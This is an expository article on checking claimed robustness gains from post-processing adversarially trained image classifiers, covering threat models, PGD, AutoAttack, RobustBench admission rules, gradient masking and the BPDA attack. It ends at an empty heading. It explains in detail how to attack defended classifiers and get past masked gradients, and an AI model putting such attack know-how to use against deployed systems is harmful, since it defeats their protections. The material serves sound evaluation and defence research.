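# Verifying claimed robustness gains from post-processing adversarially trained models

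## What is post-processing of an adversarially trained model, and what would count as a real gain?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of a panda picture. The classifier labels the original "panda", but after an attacker adds a pattern too faint for the human eye to notice, the classifier labels it as something else.

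Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and image they tried, they found a hard-to-see change that produced a wrong label. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. Many of the examples also fooled a second network that had a different design or was trained on different images.

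Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, is the most durable remedy so far. It is slow, so a number of methods leave the training alone and modify the finished model instead, which is called post-processing. The typical claim is that post-processing raises robust accuracy by one or two percentage points over the base model, meaning the adversarially trained model before modification. Whether to believe this claim depends on what the reported accuracy measures.

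### The threat model

"Slightly" needs a number before anybody can test it. The threat model supplies one: it is the set $\Delta$ of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may add to an image $x$. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (32 × 32 pixels, three colours), and two limits are common:

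$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \tfrac{8}{255} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le 0.5$$

The first, the largest-change norm, lets the attacker change every number in the image by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The second limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other. Moving all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the second limit, while moving a single number by 0.5 satisfies the second limit but is about sixteen times the first. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses another threat model, which limits how many pixels change, with a budget of twenty for robust CIFAR-10 models. A robustness figure therefore can't be interpreted without its threat model, and two figures are comparable only under the same one.

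In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) limit how much an attacker can change a picture. They use limits from earlier literature, chosen so that the picture's true label should stay the same. They also assume that the attacker knows the model completely.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

An attacker with that much knowledge can use calculus. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the network with weights $\theta$ becomes less confident in the correct label $y$. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the image and moves the image so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step of the full permitted size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller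 steps:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection that brings the image back into the permitted set after each step. Under the largest-change norm, the projection clips any number that differs from its original value by more than 8/255.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

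$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the worst permitted change to an image, and the outer minimisation is the training, which chooses weights for which even that change does little harm. In practice, training runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the results. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per batch in their CIFAR-10 experiments, which adds seven gradient computations to every update. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes earlier training on adversarial examples as impractical at the time because each example needed its own computationally intensive optimisation.

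FGSM was a way around this that took less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that when large changes to the input were permitted, a network trained on FGSM examples overfitted to them and had no robustness against PGD. The same network would have looked highly robust if tested with FGSM alone.

Training against PGD worked much better, but it lowered their wide network's accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3%. Under attack at 8/255, the same adversarially trained network kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps.

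### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images,

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum makes this a worst case: one bad $\delta$ anywhere in the permitted set loses the image.

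An attack tries only some of the permitted changes to an image. If one of them fools the model, anyone can confirm it by running the model on the altered image. If none does, the evaluation counts the image as a success for the model, even though a change the attack didn't try might have worked. The accuracy $M$ that remains after an attack is therefore never below the true robust accuracy $R$, and may be far above it.

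How far measured robust accuracy exceeds the true value depends on the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group. Accuracy was 53.10% under the attack that uses no gradients, 44.75% under each of two others, and 44.28% under the strongest. The four together form AutoAttack, now the standard test, which counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds. That gave 44.04%, lower than any single attack, because the attacks succeed on partly different images. All of these figures are valid upper bounds on the network's true robust accuracy, which is unknown. In attack papers, such as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

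Exact robust accuracy is impractical to compute for large networks. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and that exact methods do not scale. Mathematical certificates give lower bounds, but these are often very loose unless the network was trained for certification from the start. The public leaderboard RobustBench has one CIFAR-10 model, a small five-layer network, for which the proven lower bound (32.24%) nearly meets the upper bound from attacks (32.64%). That model also misclassifies more than half of all unmodified images.

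### Measured gain and true gain

We call the difference $S = M - R$ the attack shortfall. It is the share of test images that the attack could have broken but didn't. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the same quantity in terms of error instead of accuracy and calls it a model's "obscurity to an adversary". The shortfall depends on both the attack and the model.

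Now compare a processed model $p$ with its base model $b$. Since $M = R + S$ for each of them,

$$M_p - M_b = (R_p + S_p) - (R_b + S_b) = \underbrace{(R_p - R_b)}_{\text{true gain}} + \underbrace{(S_p - S_b)}_{\text{change in shortfall}}$$

A measured gain is the true gain plus whatever the processing did to the attack. With invented round numbers, in percent:

| | Base model | Processed model | Difference |
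|---|---|---|---|
| True robust accuracy | 60.0 | 59.0 | −1.0 |
| Attack shortfall | 0.5 | 3.0 | +2.5 |
| Measured accuracy | 60.5 | 62.0 | +1.5 |

After processing, 150 more of the 10,000 test images survive the attack, but 100 fewer can withstand every permitted change. A paper would report the number that survive the attack, shown in the bottom row, because nobody can observe the numbers in the other two rows.

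The attack does not have to be perfect for the comparison to be fair. If it overestimates both models' robust accuracy by half a percentage point, the errors cancel and the measured gain is exactly right. But running the same attack with the same settings on both models does not make the overestimates equal, and most claims go wrong here. There is decent evidence that the overestimate is small for an ordinary adversarially trained network, but no such evidence for a network with a new component. Uesato and colleagues attacked one ordinary adversarially trained network with PGD and then with a method that uses no gradients, and the second attack broke only 0.2% of images that PGD had missed. They rightly call this far from conclusive, but it suggests that PGD's overestimate was small for that network.

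Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant can produce a measured robustness gain when the true gain is exactly zero. The highest score stays the highest, so no decision changes on any image, attacked or not. But the usual loss function turns the scores into probabilities, and after the multiplication the probability of the chosen class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in. This is a simple case of gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer help to find them. Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 model. A gradient attack on the usual loss left 79.67% accuracy, hardly less than the 81.30% on unmodified images, while AutoAttack left 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant before the attack made plain PGD far more effective.

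A real gain means $R_p > R_b$, and a strict proof would need a lower bound on the processed model that lies above an upper bound on the base. Nobody has such a lower bound for large networks. A more practical requirement is an attack on the processed model that takes the added component into account and is as strong as the attack on the base. If a better attack lowered the processed model's score in the table from 62.0% to 60.2%, the evidence for a gain would be gone, since the base model scored 60.5%. This would not show that processing had done harm, because 60.5% is also only an upper bound.

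### Four kinds of post-processing

The methods differ in what they do to the gradients, and so in how much they threaten the comparison.

Some methods add or alter layers in the trained model. MeanSparse, for example, inserts an operator that flattens small variations of the internal features around their mean. Every gradient from the output back to the image then passes through this operator. Where the operator is flat or nearly flat, the gradient shrinks or disappears, which weakens gradient-based attacks even if the model is no more robust.

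**Mixtures with another model** typically average the outputs of a robust classifier and a more accurate ordinary one. This also changes the gradients. For a mixture $h = (1-\lambda)f + \lambda g$ with a fixed weight $\lambda$, the gradient is $(1-\lambda)\nabla f + \lambda\nabla g$, so the attack follows a weighted average of the two models' gradients. If the weight depends on the image, the gradient has an additional term, $(g-f)\nabla\lambda$. These changes don't necessarily block an attack, but settings that worked well against $f$ may work less well against $h$.

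Some methods **change the weights**, commonly by averaging the weights the network passed through during training and using the average in place of the final ones. This changes the numbers but not the sequence of operations, so a gradient attack works on the same kind of function as before. The shortfall should therefore stay about the same, which makes this kind of post-processing the easiest to trust. That isn't guaranteed, because the zero-gain trick described above, multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a thousand, is also a change to the weights.

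Some methods do **extra computation at test time**, such as an optimisation that "cleans" each image before classification. These methods interfere with gradients the most, because the attacker has to differentiate through the whole procedure. Uesato and colleagues tested one of them, PixelDefend, which slightly changes an image to make it more probable under a generative model. It kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against adversarial examples they had computed on the undefended network. Gradients through the cleaning loop vanish, so they estimated an attack direction from the model's outputs on slightly changed copies of the image, and accuracy fell to about 10%. They tested PixelDefend by itself, but remark that many papers add such components to a network after adversarial training, and that the combination does not remove the problem. Croce and colleagues exclude models with an optimisation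 loop from their benchmark, along with randomised models and models whose gradients are zero.

### "Better than the base" and "first on the leaderboard"

The base model is the right comparison because it and the processed model share the same architecture, training data and adversarial training. Any difference in true robust accuracy or in shortfall therefore comes from the processing. Models from different groups differ in all of these respects. For example, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench (as of April 2026) used 300 million additional synthetic training images, several of the next ones used 50 million, and many entries used none.

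Papers often make both comparisons together. *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compares its "post-trained" models with their own base models and with published results for other defences in the same table. Only the comparison with the base models bears on whether the post-training helped, because the comparison with other defences depends heavily on how good the base model was.

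A post-processed model's gain over its base and its high rank on a leaderboard are separate claims, and either can hold without the other. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists one network at 62.54% robust accuracy with weight averaging and 61.56% without it. Averaging therefore gives a measured gain of almost a point, but the averaged model ranks 24th. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, a mixture called MixedNUTS ranks third with 41.80%. The leader, a plain adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the robust half of the mixture, has 42.66%, so MixedNUTS ranks high without any gain in robust accuracy over that network. Its advantage is that it classifies 83.08% of unmodified images correctly, against the leader's 75.22%.

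The easiest way to set a robustness record is to post-process the current leading model. Any increase in measured robust accuracy is then enough, even if it occurs only because the attack misses more of the adversarial examples that exist.

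## How do AutoAttack and RobustBench produce the number behind a claim?

RobustBench first scores a model with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order: APGD with the cross-entropy loss, APGD with the difference of logits ratio loss, FAB, and Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

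### Auto-PGD and the usual loss

Plain PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and Croce and Hein found that this choice strongly affects the result. They also found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, so running the attack longer adds little.

Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step to the progress of the attack. At a limit of 8/255 it starts with steps of 16/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range of a pixel value in one move. Each update combines three quarters of the new move with a quarter of the previous one. At certain checkpoints APGD halves the step if either of these holds:

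- fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far hasn't improved since.

After each halving, the search resumes from the best altered image so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search spends a long time on the whole permitted set before becoming increasingly local. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, where extremely large steps happened to work best.

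AutoAttack first runs APGD once on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss in training. Let $z_i$ be the network's raw score (its logit) for class $i$, and $p_i$ the probability computed from the scores. For an image with correct class $y$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\bigl(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\bigr)$$

If the network is almost certain of the right answer, every $p_i$ in this sum is close to 0 and the gradient nearly vanishes. This is the masking by overconfident scores described earlier, and a better step size doesn't fix it. On one published CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with this loss and 0% under APGD with the second loss.

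### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

The second loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Sort the scores from highest to lowest and call them $s_1, s_2, s_3$ and so on, and let $r$ be the highest score of any wrong class. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - r}{s_1 - s_3}$$

The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the denominator is the highest score minus the third highest. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand gives −2,000/4,000, which is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels in both differences. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive once another class has the highest score.

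AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}$$

The denominator has to change because the old one would equal the numerator whenever the target class ranked third, keeping the loss at −1 whatever the attacker did. APGD runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 and nine of 99 on CIFAR-100.

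The targeted version left models with lower accuracy than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes), once by more than 12 points. It is also the most dependable of the four attacks. Across the models Croce and Hein tested, it was never more than 12 points worse than the best attack on the same model. The largest gaps for the other three were 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 59 for FAB and 70 for Square Attack.

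DLR only fixes masking that arises at the end of the network, where scores become probabilities. Its gradient is still a combination of the gradients $\nabla_x z_i$. If a layer inside the network makes those vanish, DLR gives the attack no more useful a gradient than cross-entropy does.

### FAB and Square Attack

APGD tries to increase a loss while staying inside the permitted set. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and succeeds if that change is within the limit. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat. The untargeted version of FAB needs the gradient of every class's score at each iteration, which takes too much computation with a hundred or a thousand classes. AutoAttack therefore runs FAB, too, on nine target classes.

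*Square Attack* describes a random search that changes square patches of an image at random positions and keeps the total change close to the limit. The attack uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. This makes it a useful backup to the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack, but it is weaker than the full ensemble. On seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks near the top of Croce and Hein's table, accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher under Square Attack alone than under the full AutoAttack. Square Attack usually misses images that only a strong gradient attack can break.

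### Why fixed settings made results comparable

The standard version of AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model: 100 iterations for each gradient attack, nine target classes for each targeted attack, no restarts for the cross-entropy attack, and 5,000 queries for Square Attack. Evaluators therefore can't weaken the attack by tuning it badly for a new model.

Before AutoAttack, each group tested its own defence with its own version of PGD. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and got a lower accuracy than the original papers for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13. The ranking also changed. One CIFAR-10 model fell from its reported 68.7% to 36.45%, below another whose accuracy barely changed, from 52.81% to 52.84%. The second model's paper had used 180 restarts of a PGD variant with 200 iterations each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

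Even a reasonable PGD test isn't interchangeable with AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) notes that the 40-step PGD attack it used for quick measurements tends to give accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does. Comparing a processed model's PGD accuracy with the base model's AutoAttack figure from the leaderboard would therefore show a gain of about one point even if the processing had no effect.

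The name AutoAttack covers several versions, so it doesn't identify which test was run. The AutoAttack documentation (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists a more compute-intensive version with five restarts of the untargeted attacks, and another for randomised models. This last version runs two untargeted APGD attacks that average gradients over 20 passes. It includes neither FAB nor Square Attack, so it has no gradient-free check.

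A drawback of a fixed test is that everyone who designs a defence knows it in advance. Someone who tries ten variants of a new layer and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack accuracy may have found the layer against which AutoAttack's settings work least well, even without intending to cheat. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence and say that it isn't the ultimate attack.

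### The warning flags

One of AutoAttack's warnings is that the evaluation may be unreliable. It appears if Square Attack, a random search, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have run. When the gradient attacks work properly on a model, Square Attack should find almost no additional adversarial examples.

Croce and colleagues based this rule on a single case, a CIFAR-10 network with an unusual activation function that keeps only the largest values in each layer. Square Attack lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, leaving it at 18.50% under the full AutoAttack. Running Square Attack 30 times from random starting points instead of once lowered this to 7.40%, so the warning was justified and the original figure was far too high.

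Since September 2021 the software also checks for features that make the standard version unsuitable, such as randomness in the model. A warning is a good reason to distrust a result, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the result is reliable. A component triggers the 0.2-point rule only if it hides adversarial examples that a random search can find within 5,000 queries. The three MeanSparse entries in the CIFAR tables are not flagged, although an adapted attack lowered the accuracy of all three.

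### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench accepts a model only if it meets three conditions, and Croce and colleagues give a reason for each.

The model must generally have **non-zero gradients** with respect to the image. A model that rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, for example, has zero gradients almost everywhere. Attackers then need either gradient-free methods, which are weaker, or a substitute gradient designed for that model, which is hard to standardise.

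The model must also be **deterministic**. If it can classify the same image differently on different runs, robust accuracy needs another definition, and the randomness adds noise to every gradient estimate. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that even gradient-free attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles, for instance when the models in the ensemble mask their gradients.

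Finally, the model must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image, because computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation. Attacks on defences that use such a loop usually need hand-designed losses.

Because the first condition includes the words "in general", a layer that is flat over part of its range, and so blocks some gradients but not all, doesn't clearly violate it. Many layers added in post-processing are of this kind.

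New entries also need a public paper, and the model's creators must share its weights with the maintainers, though they don't have to make them public. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They can temporarily list a model based on its creators' own AutoAttack run, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it if they never receive the weights.

The evaluation covers all 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at the limits given earlier. For ImageNet, the largest-change limit is 4/255, and the command that Croce and colleagues publish for reproducing an evaluation uses 5,000 images. Each image therefore accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR and 0.02 on ImageNet.

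### The two accuracy columns

A RobustBench table lists each model's AutoAttack accuracy and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation. RobustBench ranks models by best known robust accuracy, so a MeanSparse model with 75.28% AutoAttack accuracy ranks below a model with 73.71%.

Anyone can submit a stronger evaluation. Croce and colleagues provide a form in the project's public code repository and ask for attacks designed for particular models, especially those AutoAttack has flagged. Some of the lower figures come from the model's developers, others from later attack papers or the maintainers. A note under the entry's title identifies the attack that produced the lower figure.

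Readers can't tell from the table whether a model withstood stronger attacks or was never attacked again, because the best known figure equals the AutoAttack figure in both cases. As of 2 April 2026, the best known figure is below the AutoAttack figure for only 16 of the 99 entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. For the other 83, the best known figure comes from AutoAttack or from an attack that did no better.

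### How tight is AutoAttack on ordinary networks?

Eleven of those 16 entries are adversarially trained networks with no added defensive component. Their creators had also tested them with another attack, MultiTargeted. Combining it with AutoAttack lowered their accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points compared with AutoAttack alone, or 1 to 13 images out of 10,000.

CIFAR-100 and ImageNet offer a harder test, because there AutoAttack leaves most wrong classes untried. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the nine classes with the highest scores are often not the nine easiest to reach. A class may be far behind in score and still catch up quickly as the image changes. For an image that the network assigns to class $\ell$, they rank the other classes by

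$$\frac{z_\ell(x) - z_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x z_\ell(x) - \nabla_x z_j(x) \rVert}$$

and attack those with the smallest values first. The numerator is the distance class $j$ has to make up, and the denominator is the speed at which it can do so. For a linear classifier, this ranking provably finds the class that takes the smallest change in Euclidean length. Real networks aren't linear, and the experiments use the largest-change norm, so in practice the ratio is a rule of thumb. Melamed and colleagues support it with measurements showing that the networks behave almost linearly over the short distance to an adversarial example.

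MALT computes the ratio for the 100 highest-scoring classes, then runs APGD with the DLR loss on the best nine. It uses none of the other three attacks. On two ImageNet images that AutoAttack failed to break, the classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by score, so AutoAttack had never targeted them.

It is also much cheaper. In the worst case AutoAttack needs 9,727 passes through the network per image:

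| Attack | Passes per image |
|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 200 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 |
| **AutoAttack in total** | **9,727** |
| **MALT in total** | **1,900** |

MALT uses 1,900 passes in total, 100 for the ranking and 1,800 for the attacks. In tests, it ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack's early attacks succeed on more images and its slow ones therefore run on fewer.

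MALT found very little that AutoAttack had missed. On the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, it lowered the leading model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image, and another model's from 38.83% to 38.77%. Melamed and colleagues report reductions of 0 to 0.07 points across the four CIFAR-100 networks in their paper and 0.02 to 0.06 points across five ImageNet networks. MALT also broke every image that AutoAttack broke. The CIFAR-100 figures are, if anything, conservative, because APGD's results vary slightly from run to run and the count includes only extra images that MALT broke by targeting a class outside AutoAttack's nine.

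These experiments also show that the "best known" column can be out of date. The largest of the CIFAR-100 reductions, from 36.88% to 36.81%, is still missing from the leaderboard nearly two years later.

So for an adversarially trained network without post-processing, the AutoAttack figure is probably accurate to within 0.1 or 0.2 points, well below the gains of one or two points that post-processing papers claim. The error could be larger, because MALT and the main part of AutoAttack both use APGD, with different targets, and would both miss an adversarial example that APGD can't reach. All of this evidence comes from networks without post-processing, so it supports only the base model's number.

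### The current tables

The top three entries on each CIFAR leaderboard, in copies of 2 April 2026 (CIFAR-10) and 3 April 2026 (CIFAR-100), are these, with accuracies in percent:

| Dataset and rank | Model | Unmodified images | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues, large network | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
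| CIFAR-10, 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller network | 93.11 | 71.59 | 71.59 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | Plain network, 50 million synthetic images | 75.22 | 42.67 | 42.66 |
| CIFAR-100, 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 75.13 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| CIFAR-100, 3 | MixedNUTS | 83.08 | 41.91 | 41.80 |

The most recent ImageNet figures are from July 2024, when Melamed and colleagues tested five of the leading models. The best, a large Swin network, kept 59.84% accuracy under MALT and 59.90% under AutoAttack. Newer models may have passed it.

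Progress at the top of the CIFAR-10 table has been slow. The best model that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 had 59.53% robust accuracy at the 8/255 perturbation limit. By 2024, the current leader had raised that by about 14 points, and no entry had overtaken it by April 2026. If modifying an already trained network really added a point and a half with little compute, it would be a substantial advance.

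### Attacked images that people also get wrong

The top-ranked model still fails on more than a quarter of the test images, but some of those failures may be impossible to eliminate. RobustBench's scoring treats a change of up to 8/255 as never altering what a picture shows, and Bartoldson and colleagues found evidence that it sometimes does.

They first trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. With perfect synthetic data it has the form

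$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the remaining letters are constants that they estimated. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink to nothing, but $E$ remains. The accuracy that corresponds to it is about 90%. This is a long extrapolation from networks that had barely passed 70%, so on its own it would be thin evidence for a ceiling.

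Three people and the AI model GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the study's best network, and the people also rated their confidence as high or low. The people averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked images and about 25 points higher on the originals. If they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the limit from the formula.

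Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the object into a different animal or vehicle. The rest no longer showed anything clear. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

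The two estimates agree closely, but neither is precise. All three people belonged to the research team. The images were also made to fool this particular network rather than people, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness under attack. A model could score above 90% by keeping the original label on every invalid image, because the benchmark would count those answers as correct, but that wouldn't mean its perception was better than a person's. A classifier with human-like perception would probably score around 90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which puts the leader about 16 points below that level rather than 26 points below 100%.

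Invalid images also affect what a small gain means. An improvement of 1.5 points is 150 images, and this one test had almost five times as many invalid images. If a processed model still labels an attacked picture "horse" when people now see a deer, RobustBench counts that as robustness too.

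## How can an added component defeat an attack, and how is the attack adapted to it?

The gradient attacks in AutoAttack only work if a small step along the gradient tends to bring the model closer to an error. With gradient masking, it no longer does. The attacker then has to obtain a usable gradient, and the right way to do that depends on how the added component caused the masking.

### Three ways to spoil a gradient

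Gradient masking sometimes arises by accident in training, when a network learns gradients that point the wrong way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied masking caused directly by a defence's design. They called it obfuscated gradients and identified three forms.

A component shatters gradients when its slope is missing or wrong. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and the row stays the same until the value passes 0.7, when another zero becomes a one. The slope is zero between these jumps and undefined at them. Rounding errors can also shatter the gradients of a component that is mathematically smooth. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe a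 defence whose code in effect took the exponential of some values and then the logarithm of the result. These steps cancel out mathematically, but they made the gradients unstable. The researchers removed the redundant steps, changed the loss and targeted every wrong class with five restarts, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 57% to below 5%.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. If a component resizes each image at random, every run gives a different gradient, and an attack step that works at one size may fail at the next.

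Gradients vanish or explode when a component repeats a computation many times, feeding each result into the next round. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product with one factor per round. If every factor is 0.3, the product after a hundred rounds is about $5 \times 10^{-53}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. If every factor is 3, the product is too large to store in single precision.

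Athalye and colleagues looked for these effects in nine defences from the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR, all claimed to be robust against an attacker who knows the whole model. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. They couldn't reduce the robustness of the other two, both forms of adversarial training, below the claimed level.

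These counts describe the field eight years ago, and their attack techniques have since become standard. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) repeats the three forms, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists two of the techniques among the classical attacks.

### BPDA

The best known of these techniques is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues developed for shattered gradients. Computing a gradient takes two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the network and stores every intermediate value. The backward pass starts at the loss and multiplies by the slopes of each layer in turn until it reaches the image.

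Suppose the layers before the added component turn the image $x$ into $u = b(x)$, the component $a$ turns that into $v = a(u)$, and the remaining layers compute the class scores from $v$. The gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = J_b(x)^{\top}\, J_a(u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

where $J$ stands for a layer's table of slopes, its Jacobian. If $J_a(u)$ is zero, the whole product is zero, however informative the other two factors are.

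BPDA replaces only that factor. The attacker picks a differentiable function $g$ that behaves roughly like $a$ and computes

$$J_b(x)^{\top}\, J_g(u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L \qquad \text{with } v = a(u)$$

The forward pass is still exact, so $\nabla_v L$ is evaluated at the value the real component produced. If the component changes its input only a little, $g$ can be the identity function, and the backward pass skips the component.

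Each round of the attack has three steps:

1. Run the real model on the current image, and stop if it gives a wrong answer.
2. Compute the gradient with the substitute in place of the component's slopes.
3. Take an ordinary PGD step and project the image back into the permitted set.

An attack on an image succeeds only if the real model misclassifies the altered image. A poor substitute therefore weakens the attack but can't produce a false success, so the remaining accuracy is still an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

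### An example with one unit

For example, a component with a single input might output 0 when the input is within 0.5 of zero and otherwise pass the input through unchanged. The classifier switches to the wrong class when the component's output exceeds 0.55. The input starts at 0.2 and the attacker may move it by up to 0.4, so it can end anywhere between −0.2 and 0.6.

The output is 0 at 0.2 and at all nearby inputs, so the true gradient is zero. A PGD step is the step size times the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero. PGD therefore stays at 0.2 however many steps it takes, and the evaluation counts the input as robust.

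BPDA with the identity as its substitute uses a slope of 1 instead. With a step size of 0.2 it proceeds like this:

| Steps taken | Input | Real output | True slope | Slope BPDA uses | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | correct |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | correct |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | wrong |

The first step seems to have no effect, because the real output is still 0. The second step moves the input out of the flat region and past 0.55.

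Without the component, an input of 0.6 would also flip the class, so the component gives no protection here. Plain PGD would break the base model but fail on the processed one, so the measured gain would be one image when the true gain is zero.

With only one unit, random restarts would also solve the problem, because an eighth of the permitted range lies above 0.5, where the true slope is 1 and PGD works. But a layer in a real network has thousands of units, and an attack may need many of them to leave their flat regions at the same time. For twenty independent units, the chance that a random start puts all of them in that eighth is about one in $10^{18}$. The MeanSparse operator has a similar flat region.

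### Choosing the substitute

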